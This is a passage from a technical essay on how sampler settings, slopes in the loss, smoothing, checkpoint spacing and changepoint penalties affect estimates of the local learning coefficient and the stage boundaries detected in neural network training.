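The same thing happens with a published setting for transformers. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used γ = 0.01, which would eventually let an unconstrained weight spread by 10. Its chains ran for 4,000 steps with ε = 0.00005, enough for a spread of only 0.45. Over the 1,500 draws kept from each chain, the average variance of such a weight is about 0.16, the same as γ ≈ 6 would give in unlimited time. So in flat directions, the step size and chain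 length kept the weights near their starting point, and doubling the chain length would have let them spread further at the same γ.

### Which directions count

Suppose one weight has the loss μw²/2, where μ is the curvature. The target distribution is then a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), and the average loss is μ/2 times that variance. Multiplying by nβ gives the estimate for this weight. Contributions from separate directions add, so for a quadratic loss with curvatures μ the estimate is

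λ̂ = ½ Σ (nβμ/γ) / (1 + nβμ/γ)

Ji and colleagues use this formula to separate the effect of curvature from everything else in an LLC estimate. A direction whose curvature is far above γ/nβ contributes almost the correct value of 1/2. If the curvature equals γ/nβ, the direction contributes 1/4, and if it is far below γ/nβ, the contribution is proportional to the curvature.

When nβ/γ is large, the estimate counts the curved directions. When nβ/γ is small, the estimate is nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, a sum that doesn't affect the true LLC.

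The estimated LLC can fall between two checkpoints in one regime and rise in the other. Suppose checkpoint A has 100 directions of curvature 1, and a later checkpoint B has 10 directions of curvature 100. The true LLC falls from 50 to 5. At nβ/γ = 10 the estimate also falls, from 45.5 to 5.0. At nβ/γ = 0.001 it rises from 0.05 to 0.45, because it is then roughly proportional to the sum of the curvatures, which is 100 at A and 1,000 at B.

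Settings between these extremes can create a boundary. Suppose the network moves from A to B over 1,000 training steps, with the number of directions and their curvature each changing by a constant percentage per step. Halfway through, it has about 32 directions of curvature 10.

| nβ/γ | Estimate at A | Estimate at B | Curve between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Rises throughout |
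| 0.05 | 2.4 | 4.2 | Peaks at step 650 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Peaks at step 500 |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 4.8 | Peaks at step 350 |
| 10 | 45.5 | 5.0 | Falls throughout |

The estimated LLC has an artificial peak that the true LLC lacks. The peak appears when the curvature passes γ/(nβ), so doubling γ delays it by 150 steps, or 15 per cent of the transition. A plateau rule would mark this peak as a stage boundary.

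The count and the sum can diverge similarly in real training runs. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) follows small networks learning modular addition, a task on which networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated LLC and the estimated sum of curvatures both peaked before the networks began to generalise, then fell. Once accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling towards a plateau, but the sum of curvatures started to rise. A detector with a very small nβ/γ would follow the sum and could place a boundary where it starts to rise, even though the LLC curve has no turn there.

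No ratio is clearly right for a large network, because the curvatures may not fall into a steep group and a flat group. Ji and colleagues found no gap between steep and flat curvatures in a Pythia model, so the count kept growing as they raised the ratio.

### Why the temperature departs from theory

Furman and Lau trace the theoretical choice, β = 1/log n, to a 2013 theorem by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The reasoning starts from the free energy, a quantity in Bayesian statistics that weighs how well a region of parameter space fits the data against how complex it is. For n data points, the free energy of the region around w* is approximately

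nL(w*) + λ log n

Rearranging the definition of the LLC estimate gives the average total loss of the draws as

nE[L(w)] = nL(w*) + λ/β

The two expressions are equal when β = 1/log n, so at that temperature the average loss of the draws gives the free energy directly. Estimating λ alone doesn't require that exact temperature. Cai cites a proof by Toru Imai that a related estimator, based on the variance of the loss, approaches the right value for β = c/log n, where c is a constant. The theory therefore allows different values of c even with unlimited data, and it doesn't determine which works best for a particular network and chain length.

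Sampling at the theoretical value takes far more computation. For a million examples, nβ = n/log n is about 72,000. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 100, the chain would diverge in any direction with curvature above about 0.05. At nβ = 21.7, the limit is about 180. Equal stability at the theoretical value would require a step size about 3,300 times smaller, and the chain would then need about 3,300 times as many steps to spread equally far in flat directions. Hoogland and colleagues add that the gradient term eventually overwhelms the injected noise, which requires larger batches as well as longer chains.

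They therefore replace the number of data points n with the batch size m and set nβ = m/log m. For the language models, m was 100, the largest batch that fitted in memory, which gives nβ = 21.7. This makes the sampler manageable but makes the measurement depend on the hardware. On a machine that could hold batches of 1,000, nβ would be 145 and, with γ still at 100, nβ/γ would rise from 0.22 to 1.45. That change would remove the artificial peak in the example above.

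Other studies fix nβ. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues set it to 30 for a small language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), and Carroll and colleagues used the same value for regression transformers. Fixing nβ stops readings from changing with the batch size, but nβ/γ still varies widely between studies.

| Model | nβ | γ | nβ/γ |
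|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 21.7 | 300 | 0.07 |
| Small language model (Wang and colleagues) | 30 | 200 | 0.15 |
| Two-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 21.7 | 100 | 0.22 |
| Regression transformer (Hoogland and colleagues) | 67 | 67 | 1 |
| Regression transformer (Carroll and colleagues) | 30 | 0.01 | 3,000 |
| Two-weight loss u²v² (Cai) | 10,000 | 0.25 | 40,000 |

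The figure of 3,000 overstates the difference between the two regression transformers, because short chains limit how far the samples spread. In flat directions, the effective ratio for Carroll and colleagues is about 5. For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues give γ as 100 in the text but 200 in the table of settings. Using 200 would halve the ratio to 0.11.

Toy testbeds are at the high end of the range for nβ/γ. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and the theoretical temperature for deep linear networks, which would make nβ/γ about 72,000 for a million examples. At that ratio, a direction counts almost fully if its curvature is well above 0.00001, whereas in the two-layer language model the curvature has to be well above 5. An accurate count on a deep linear network is therefore weak evidence that the estimator counts directions in a language model, where many directions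 that would count almost fully at the toy setting might contribute only in proportion to their curvature.

### Checkpoints on a slope

So far the checkpoint has been at a minimum of the loss. A mid-training checkpoint is on a slope, where the draws can lower the loss just by moving downhill.

A purely linear loss isolates this effect. Let the loss near the checkpoint be L(w*) + g·x, where x is the displacement and g the gradient. The target distribution is proportional to exp(−nβ g·x − γ‖x‖²/2), which is a Gaussian centred on x = −nβg/γ, with variance 1/γ in each direction. The average loss of the draws is lower than the checkpoint's by nβ‖g‖²/γ, which yields the negative estimate given earlier:

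λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

Imai's estimator is (nβ)² times the variance of the loss among the draws, so it doesn't require a comparison with the checkpoint's loss. At a minimum of the loss, with enough data, it approaches the same coefficient as the usual estimate. On the linear slope, the variance of the loss is ‖g‖²/γ, so Imai's estimate is (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. The usual estimate has the same size but is negative. Neither reflects any curvature, because a linear loss has none. Doubling nβ quadruples the size of both estimates, and doubling γ halves it.

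Most checkpoints have both a slope and curvature. When the pull is strong enough to dominate the curvature, Cai's expansion of the usual estimate becomes

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/γ) [ ½ Σμ − nβ‖g‖² ]

Increasing the localization strength γ further shrinks the curvature and gradient terms by the same factor. The estimates become smaller and less noisy, but the gradient term's relative contribution stays the same. Of the two settings, only nβ changes that contribution. For example, if the curvatures sum to 1,000, the squared gradient is 4 and γ is 10,000, the estimate is about 0.9 at nβ = 21.7 and −8.0 at nβ = 217.

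If γ is already large, doubling it halves the whole curve and leaves every peak where it was, so the boundaries look stable even if the curve mostly follows the gradient. Varying nβ is a stricter check because it can move peaks wherever the gradient and the curvature change at different rates.

A very weak pull doesn't solve the problem either. For one direction with curvature μ, the usual estimate then tends to

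½ − nβ·g²/(2μ)

where g²/(2μ) is how far the loss can still fall in that direction. At nβ = 21.7, a possible improvement of 0.1 subtracts about 2.2 from the estimate, more than four fully counted directions add. As training uses up the available improvement, the estimate rises even if the curvature stays the same.

The variance-based estimate behaves better here. In a curved direction, the gradient's contribution disappears as localization weakens, because the samples settle around the minimum. But the minimum may be far from the checkpoint, in which case the estimate describes a region that training has not yet reached. When localization is strong, the estimate mostly measures the size of the gradient.

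### Cai's MNIST networks

Cai tested how much these choices matter during real training. Cai trained five small three-layer image classifiers, each from its own random start, on MNIST's handwritten digits for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Cai saved every network after each epoch and ran five chains from each checkpoint with nβ = 10,000. Cai set γ so that the pull gave each weight a spread equal to the typical size of the network's weights at that checkpoint. Because this size changes during training, γ changes too.

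The variance-based estimate must be corrected for sampling noise. Each loss value comes from a random sample of images, so two evaluations of the same parameters differ slightly. The estimate multiplies the variance by (nβ)², here 100 million, so even a little noise makes it large. Cai evaluated the loss on 512 separate batches of 64 images at each draw, used the spread among the 512 values to estimate how much variance noise adds to their average, and subtracted that amount from the variance between draws.

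The correction lowered the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58 on the one-weight loss u², with artificial noise and 64 evaluations per draw. A noise-free walk with the same step size would give 0.55.

In all five classifiers, the corrected variance fell by 86 to 88 per cent, reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28 to 39 per cent by epoch 100. The uncorrected variance, which is the sum of the corrected variance and the noise contribution, kept falling. Between epochs 40 and 100, the corrected variance rose by 48.3 but the average noise contribution fell by 290.5, so the uncorrected variance fell by 242.2. Noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40, so a change in noise could hide the rise in the corrected variance.

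The usual estimate, computed from the same chains, follows a different pattern from the other two curves. Its average was −3,161 after the first epoch, stayed negative until epoch 8, and had risen to 253 by epoch 40 and 373 by epoch 100. A rule that places boundaries at troughs would put one near epoch 40 in the corrected variance, but the other two curves have no such trough.

Even in the corrected curve, the trough is hard to date. The average stays between 175 and 182 from epoch 35 to epoch 52, so small errors can move the lowest point by many epochs. The five networks reach their lowest points between epochs 37 and 49, but this spread may reflect the flat bottom of the curve more than real differences in when they changed.

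Cai then repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with four localization scales, from half to four times the typical weight. Since γ is one over the square of the scale, this covers a 64-fold range of γ. The table gives the average changes from epoch 40 to epoch 100.

| Spread relative to typical weight | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance | Networks whose corrected variance rose | Corrected variance without the linear part |
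|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −345.9 | +5.5 | 5 of 5 | −45.4 |
| 1 | −242.2 | +48.3 | 5 of 5 | −64.8 |
| 2 | −8.3 | +101.1 | 5 of 5 | −818.3 |
| 4 | +76.1 | +53.4 | 4 of 5 | −8,998.6 |

The corrected variance fell between epochs 1 and 40 in all 20 combinations of network and scale, and rose afterwards in 19 of them. This is good evidence that the late rise is repeatable for this kind of network. The size of the rise is much less stable. At the loosest scale, the uncorrected variance also rises on average, so the contrast between the two curves disappears. A stage detector would need the trough to stay at the same epoch when γ changes, but the audit covered only three epochs per scale, too few to show whether it does.

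Cai's own caveat is in the last column. To test whether the rise came from something other than the slope, Cai calculated the full gradient at each of the three epochs, subtracted the linear change it predicts from every loss value, and recomputed the variance. After this correction, the rise mostly vanished. The late change was positive in only 3 of the 20 combinations, and the average was negative at every scale, though the results varied widely between networks.

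At the main scale, the original rise of 48.3 combines a fall of 166.6 in the variance of the linear part, a fall of 64.8 in the variance of the remainder, and a rise of 279.7 in the covariance term. Because the covariance term is so large, Cai doesn't treat the subtraction as a clean measure of curvature. Cai concludes that the corrected variance is a practical diagnostic for a stated localization scale and should not be read as an LLC. The trough may well mark a real change in how the loss responds to small movements of the weights, but it isn't evidence that the network became less and then more degenerate.

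### Estimating the LLC away from a minimum

The slope is also a theoretical problem for every curve of this kind. The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one, so strictly speaking they have no true LLC to estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues reply that strong enough localization gives stable curves in practice, and they cite two earlier results. Lau and colleagues recovered the known coefficients of deep linear networks from trained parameters that were probably not exact minima, and Chen and colleagues got sensible results during training. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the procedure may be measuring the LLC of a different loss function, one that has a critical point (a point of zero slope) at the current parameters, but they leave this idea to future work.

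One candidate for such a function comes from *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), which breaks the statistics of text into patterns ordered by strength. Keeping only the strongest gives a simplified distribution. A half-trained language model might be close to a minimum for this distribution but far from one for the full data. At the end of LM1, for example, the language model may be nearly optimal for text that contains only bigram patterns.

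The stability of the curves is weaker evidence than it seems, because strong localization stabilizes the estimate whether or not the estimate reflects degeneracy. Hoogland and colleagues also reuse the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curves smoother because neighbouring estimates share much of their sampling error. They found that this doesn't alter the overall shape of the curve.

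Their regression transformer, which learns to infer a linear rule from examples in its input, provides better evidence. From about step 20,000, the sum of its curvatures fell while the estimated LLC was still rising, and measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries in the LLC curve. So at nβ/γ = 1, the estimate depended on something other than total curvature. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of the gradient, which also changes during training.

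Calculating (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ at every checkpoint would directly test whether the slope of the loss caused a boundary. This takes one full gradient per checkpoint, which is much less computation than running the chains. If the quantity is small compared with the estimate, or nearly constant around the boundary, the slope is unlikely to be the cause. If it changes direction at the same step as the boundary, the boundary may reflect only a change in how fast the loss could still fall.

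Ji and colleagues avoid the slope by changing the loss. Their loss measures how far the model's predictions move from the checkpoint's, instead of how well they match the data. It is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum and the LLC is defined throughout training. The resulting curve describes how tightly the model's current behaviour constrains its weights, regardless of how well the model performs. The curve still depends on nβ/γ, and the example of checkpoints A and B applies unchanged.

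## Checkpoint spacing, smoothing and the tolerance for a plateau

Even if every point on the LLC curve is exact, the settings of the boundary rule can add, remove or move stage boundaries.

### The plateau rule

Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries at plateaus of the LLC curve, an idea they take from Bayesian statistics. As a Bayesian learner sees more data, it can stay near one solution and then switch quickly to another with a lower loss and a higher LLC. They expect a large network to change more gradually but still pause briefly between changes, and they treat each pause as the end of a stage. How far this analogy holds for ordinary training is an open question.

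The rule has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the LLC estimates.
2. Calculate the slope of the fitted curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero.
4. Where the slope comes close to zero without reaching it, mark a boundary if its absolute value has a local minimum there and is below a chosen tolerance.

A Gaussian process fits a smooth curve without a preset formula, based on the assumption that the curve has similar values at nearby times. It gives an estimate and a margin of error at every time. One setting controls how far apart two times can be and still have similar values, and another controls how much of the scatter counts as measurement error. Raising either makes the curve smoother. If the checkpoints are close together, the fit works roughly like a moving average that gives less weight to more distant checkpoints.

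The fourth step handles pauses in a rise or a fall. At a peak or trough the slope changes sign, so it passes through zero. During a pause the slope may only dip to a small positive value, and the tolerance determines whether the dip counts. Without the local-minimum condition, every checkpoint within the tolerance would become a separate boundary.

Once researchers have fixed the checkpoint spacing, smoothing, time axis and tolerance, the rule runs without human judgement. Hoogland and colleagues describe their smoothing as light and their tolerance as small, but give no value for either.

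The rule also works best when plateaus are short. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trains small models with reinforcement learning, and the LLC jumps between long phases and usually declines slowly within each one. Here the rule would find a trough just before each upward jump and a peak just after it, so one jump would produce two boundaries. If a phase were perfectly level, noise would determine where in it the boundary fell.

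### Plain and logarithmic time

Hoogland and colleagues use logarithmic time because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. If y is the smoothed curve and t the training step, the two slopes are related by

dy/d(log t) = t · dy/dt

Since t is positive, both slopes are zero at the same steps. The peaks and troughs of a given fitted curve are therefore the same in plain and logarithmic time. (Smoothing along a logarithmic axis would change the fitted curve itself, and could move them.)

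Pauses are less robust to the switch to logarithmic time, because it multiplies the slope by t, which tilts the dip. Suppose the slope in plain time is smallest at step 6,000 and rises from that minimum in proportion to the square of the distance from that step, doubling at a distance of d steps. The dip's position in logarithmic time then depends on d.

| Distance d (steps) | Dip in plain time | Dip in logarithmic time |
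|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Step 6,000 | Step 5,915 |
| 2,000 | Step 6,000 | Step 5,633 |
| 3,000 | Step 6,000 | Step 5,000 |
| 3,500 | Step 6,000 | None |

A brief pause hardly moves, but a long one can move by a thousand steps or more before it disappears. In general, the dip in logarithmic time vanishes once d exceeds about 58 per cent of the step at which the pause occurs.

The effect of the tolerance also depends on whether the slope is measured per step or in logarithmic time. A slope of 0.001 per step becomes 0.9 in logarithmic time at step 900 and 17 at step 17,000. With a tolerance of 5, the curve would count as a plateau at step 900 but not at step 17,000, although its slope per step is the same.

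These calculations help identify which published boundaries are most sensitive to the analysis settings. In the two-layer language model, the LLC falls during LM3, from a peak at step 6,500 to a trough at step 8,500. Neither the peak nor the trough depends on the tolerance or the choice of time axis. The boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000 are probably pauses in a rising curve, so they are less reliable.

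The regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues is a clearer case, with boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The LLC rises before step 40,000 and falls after it, so that boundary is a peak. The LLC falls on both sides of step 126,000, so that boundary is a pause in the decline, and detecting it requires the tolerance. Some independent evidence makes this boundary more credible, though it doesn't identify an exact step. The model's total curvature changes from falling to rising at around step 120,000. The weights that rescale the model's internal signals also shrink towards zero, first mainly near the output and then, after the boundary, in earlier layers too.

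### How smoothing moves a peak

Suppose an LLC curve rises with slope 3 until step 0 and then falls with slope 1. (Step 0 here is just the position of the peak.) A moving average replaces each value with the average over a window that extends w steps to either side. The slope of the averaged curve at step t is the difference between the original values at the two ends of the window, divided by 2w. The new peak is therefore where the two ends have the same height:

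3(t − w) = −(t + w)

The solution is t = w/2, so smoothing moves the peak later by a quarter of the window's full width. The window has to reach further down the shallow side to balance the steep one. For a rise with slope a and a fall with slope b, the shift is

Δt = w(a − b)/(a + b)

provided that both slopes last long enough to fill the window. A Gaussian kernel, which gives distant points gradually less weight, has a similar effect. With slopes of 3 and 1, it moves the peak by 0.67 times the kernel's standard deviation.

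The size and direction of the shift depend on the shape of the transition, which is a problem for settings tuned on toy models. If the testbed's LLC rises and falls at the same rate, the peak doesn't move at any window width, so tuning gives no reason to use a narrow window. With w = 1,000, the same detector would report the peak 500 steps late in a model whose LLC rises three times as fast as it falls, and 500 steps early in a model with the opposite shape. The detector could therefore reverse the order of the two models' transitions.

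Smoothing can also erase a stage. Suppose a cubic curve rises, falls for 2,000 steps, as the LLC does in LM3, and then rises again. A moving average with w = 1,000 shortens the fall to about 1,630 steps. If w is above about 1,730, the fall disappears, leaving at most a pause in the rise. Depending on the tolerance, the detector then reports one boundary or none, where the original curve had two.

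The same smoothing setting can span very different numbers of training steps at different points in a run. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* smooths loss curves with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation 20, partly to get a reliable estimate of the step at which the loss on new tasks is lowest. Its 2,203 checkpoints combine one set spaced every 100 steps with another spaced logarithmically. If the 20 is measured in checkpoints, the standard deviation is about 70 steps at step 300, 530 at step 3,000 and 1,600 at step 30,000. This widening suits changes that take longer later in training, but it would blur a short, late transition.

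A window also needs data from after the boundary. Placing a peak at step 6,500 with w = 1,000 requires data up to at least step 7,500. Researchers usually match transitions in LLC curves to known events after training anyway, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

### False zeros and shared random noise

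With too little smoothing, random errors produce false boundaries. *Improved Asymptotics for Zeros of Kernel Estimates* (2018) reworks a classical formula for how often a smooth random curve crosses zero. If the true LLC curve is flat, its errors are independent, and it is smoothed by a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of s steps, applying the formula to the slope of the smoothed curve gives one false boundary about every 2.6s steps. Over the 33,000 steps of LM5, that would be about 13 false boundaries for s = 1,000 and between two and three for s = 5,000.

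This result doesn't depend on the size of the errors. On a perfectly flat curve, even tiny errors make the slope change sign, so running more chains would lower the false peaks without reducing their number. More chains help where the true curve slopes, because smaller errors are less likely to reverse the sign of the slope. The paper's bound on extra zeros applies where the true slope crosses zero at an angle, as it does at an ordinary peak, but not at a pause where the slope only touches zero.

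Hoogland and colleagues reduce the visible noise by resetting the random seed at every checkpoint, so that each gets the same random pushes and batches of data. Neighbouring checkpoints then have similar errors, which largely cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, for example, the noise in the difference is about 4.5 times smaller than with independent seeds. When they compared the two methods, separate seeds added noticeable noise mainly late in training.

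Shared seeds hide part of the error by making it smooth. Suppose two groups of directions contribute to the LLC, and during training one contribution falls from 10 to 0 while the other rises from 0 to 10, so the true total stays at 10. If the shared noise sequence makes the first contribution 5 per cent too high and the second 5 per cent too low, the estimated total falls smoothly from 10.5 to 9.5. With new seeds at every checkpoint, errors of this size would appear as scatter around a flat line, and a researcher would recognise them as noise.

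Researchers can detect such errors by repeating the whole curve with several seeds and comparing the boundaries. For the regression transformer, the estimates from different seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2, but this doesn't directly give the uncertainty of a boundary's timing. Full repetition takes a lot of compute, because one pass over the two-layer language model's checkpoints took about 200 GPU hours. Resampling the existing chains would take less. Each of the 20 chains receives its own noise sequence, repeated at every checkpoint, so each chain already provides a complete LLC curve. Researchers could repeatedly draw 20 chains at random with replacement, average their curves, and apply the plateau rule. The spread of the resulting boundaries would show how much they depend on the random noise.

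The Gaussian process offers another measure of uncertainty. Its slope is also a Gaussian process, and *Accelerating Experimental Design by Incorporating Experimenter Hunches* (2019) uses this property to include prior knowledge of whether a curve rises or falls. *Quantifying the Trendiness of Trends* (2019) uses such a model to calculate how many times the slope is expected to cross zero in any interval, given the data. For an LLC curve, an expected number close to 1 within a narrow interval would suggest a well-located peak, while the same number spread over 10,000 steps would suggest a poorly located one. The method counts crossings, so it would miss pauses. With shared seeds it would also understate the uncertainty, because the fitted curve would include smooth errors.

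### Five training runs

When the language model's training was repeated, the stages across all five runs differed only in LM5, which split further in three runs. Hoogland and colleagues consider the late LLC estimates too noisy to support conclusions about these extra stages. The repeat runs also used fewer chains than the original, which makes noise a more plausible explanation for the splits.

The regression transformer showed the same five stages in all five runs, and the curves varied very little. Some of this uniformity may come from the measurement. The chains had 5,000 steps instead of 200. The team also used 190 checkpoints per run, compared with about 500 for the language model, which left fewer places for a false boundary to appear. Another part of the paper describes the regression models as starting from the same initial weights. If that applies to these five runs, they are a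 weaker test than five independent starts.

In both settings, the team reports which stages recur but gives no figure for how far each boundary moves between runs. A detector could find the same four stages in every run and still place a boundary thousands of steps earlier in one run than in another.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, do report such a spread for a different detector. They trained Pythia models of five sizes with ten random seeds each, computed statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states. The number of states was five. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the transitions came at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, with spreads between runs of 700 to 3,500 steps. In the largest, with 410 million, the first transition came at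 about step 18,000 with a spread of 22,600, even after the team excluded two unstable runs.

The small spreads are encouraging, but the last three transitions in the smallest model are almost evenly spaced. A method that has to use five states might produce that pattern by cutting a slow, steady drift into pieces of similar length, so boundaries can be repeatable without marking distinct events. The paper's text also places the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, much earlier than its table does, so the table's figures should be treated with some caution.

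### The limits of saved checkpoints

In the model with 160 million parameters, the first transition was dated to step 2,000 in all ten runs, with a reported spread of zero. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 3,000, so runs that changed hundreds of steps apart could have received the same date.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 154 checkpoints per model, saved at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens.

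| Neighbouring checkpoints | Gap in steps | Text in the gap | Gap relative to the earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 256 | 0.5 billion tokens | 100% |
| 512 and 1,000 | 488 | 1.0 billion tokens | 95% |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion tokens | 100% |
| 10,000 and 11,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion tokens | 10% |
| 100,000 and 101,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion tokens | 1% |

A sudden change can be timed only to within the gap between checkpoints. A broad peak can be located more precisely, because the values measured at several checkpoints around it show roughly where the top is. The schedule suits slow changes late in training, but van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads and several other circuits form in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, a period with only five checkpoints.

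*Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference between two checkpoints as the accumulated result of many updates. If a statistic rises and falls back between them, it can look the same at both, and neither smoothing nor a different tolerance can recover the peak.

A whole stage can fall between two checkpoints. The two-layer language model was trained on 102,400 tokens per step, about a twentieth as many as Pythia. At the same token counts, its LM3 stage would run from about step 317 to step 415 on Pythia's schedule, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. A detector that works on the small model's dense checkpoints could therefore miss an equally short stage on Pythia's. Larger models trained with larger batches won't necessarily develop after the same number of tokens, so Pythia may not go through LM3 at those steps.

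Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found a large change in that gap. They measured the geometry of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's internal representations of 96 long documents at 19 checkpoints. At step 256, almost none of the representations in the deeper layers fell in the region typical of trained models, but at step 512 the vast majority did. A second quantity, which measures how far the change made by one layer carries over to the next, dropped in the same interval.

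Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition and describe the two jumps as simultaneous. But a gradual change lasting up to 256 steps would look just as abrupt in these data, and the two changes could have happened more than 200 steps apart. Their error bars show the uncertainty at each checkpoint, but not what happened between checkpoints. The large change does show that 19 checkpoints can be enough to detect a transition in this model, even though *The Ignition Index* reported no boundary in the same model using a different statistic and the same number of checkpoints.

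Some public checkpoint schedules are denser. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also uses Stanford's GPT-2 models, which have 609 checkpoints each, including 51 between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The two suites use different batch sizes, so the same number of steps covers different amounts of text, but a tenfold difference in density still allows much finer timing.

A damaged checkpoint can also put a spike in the curve, which the plateau rule would mark as a peak. Heavy smoothing would spread the error over neighbouring checkpoints instead of removing it. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a checkpoint defect in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Recomputing the boundaries with each checkpoint left out in turn would show whether any boundary depends on a single checkpoint.

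Researchers can test the effect of checkpoint spacing before they move to a larger model. Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints of their language model, so they could keep only those that match the larger model's schedule and run the plateau rule again. They could match the spacing in tokens or as a fraction of a transition's width. If they then repeated the analysis with each kept checkpoint shifted by a few positions, they could see whether a boundary that is still detected reflects a change in the model or the choice of checkpoints.

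## Changepoint windows, penalties and alarm thresholds

The plateau rule finds places where a curve stops changing, whereas changepoint algorithms divide the curve into the segments that fit it best. To limit the number of segments, these algorithms need a penalty for each boundary if the curve is finished, or an alarm threshold if training is still running. The right value of either depends on the noise in the curve, which usually differs between a toy model and a larger one.

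### Squared error plus a penalty

Suppose a detector treats each stage as a flat stretch with noise around it. It replaces every segment by its average and adds up the squared distances between the data and these averages. Extra boundaries never make the fit worse, and a boundary at every checkpoint would make it perfect. The detector therefore minimises

Σ (yᵢ − average of its segment)² + β × (number of boundaries)

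where β is the changepoint penalty. Splitting a segment into parts of a and b checkpoints, whose averages differ by D, lowers the squared error by D²ab/(a + b). The detector makes the split if this saving is larger than β.

Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014), in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, list three common penalties. In units of the noise variance σ², and for a boundary that adds p parameters to the model, the Akaike criterion charges 2p, the Hannan–Quinn criterion 2p log log n and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) p log n, where n is the number of observations. A new boundary adds two parameters, its position and the level of the new segment, so the BIC penalty is

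β = 2σ² log n

For 200 checkpoints, the three penalties are 4.0σ², 6.7σ² and 10.6σ².

Suppose a researcher tunes a detector on a toy model whose curve has 200 checkpoints and noise of σ = 0.1, which gives a BIC penalty of 0.106. The larger model's curve also has 200 checkpoints, but its noise is σ = 0.3. The penalty is proportional to the square of the noise, so it should be nine times larger, or 0.954. If the researcher keeps 0.106, a split at any given checkpoint in a flat stretch of the new curve has a 28 per cent chance of saving more than the penalty through noise alone, compared with about 0.1 per cent under the correct penalty. With 199 places to split, the detector with the old penalty will almost certainly report noise as stages.

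The opposite transfer, from a noisy toy curve to a quieter one, hides stages. If a researcher applies the toy curve's penalty of 0.954 to a curve with σ = 0.1 that rises by 0.1 halfway through, splitting the curve at the rise reduces the squared error by 0.1² × 50 = 0.5. This is more than the correct penalty but less than 0.954, so the method misses the rise.

Rescaling each curve to unit variance before applying a fixed penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the overall variance includes the differences between stages as well as the noise. If noise makes up 4 per cent of the variance, a penalty of 2 log n on the rescaled curve is 25 times too large.

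A better approach is to estimate the noise level, σ, separately for each curve. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of changepoint detection in short ecological records, estimates σ from the median absolute deviation of the differences between neighbouring observations. Slow changes mostly cancel in these differences, and the median keeps a few large jumps from dominating the estimate. This works when each observation's noise is independent of its neighbours'.

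### Correlated noise

Neighbouring checkpoints often have similar errors. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.8 and fades geometrically with distance, the variance of a long segment's average is (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 times what it would be with independent noise. The penalty has to grow by about the same factor, so correlation alone can hurt detection as much as tripling the noise's standard deviation.

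Correlation also makes the estimate of σ too low. Neighbouring values differ less, so the estimated variance is only a fifth of the true one, and the BIC penalty based on it is then about 45 times too small. Fearnhead and Grose (2022) therefore recommend a larger penalty than BIC for positively correlated noise in *cpop*, their software package for detecting changes in slope.

This matters for LLC curves because Hoogland and colleagues reuse the same random noise at every checkpoint. If that gave neighbouring errors a correlation of 0.95, the factor would be 39 instead of 9. Smoothing a curve before passing it to a changepoint algorithm has a similar effect and also moves peaks.

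Correlated noise can make changes easier to detect if the detector models the correlation. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, such a detector can locate abrupt jumps exactly if observations become dense enough. The noise then barely changes from one observation to the next, so a jump stands out. The result concerns abrupt jumps, whereas most transitions in training are gradual.

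### Windows, binary segmentation and PELT

Once β is fixed, the algorithm still has to search for good boundaries. *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 algorithms, describes the main approaches.

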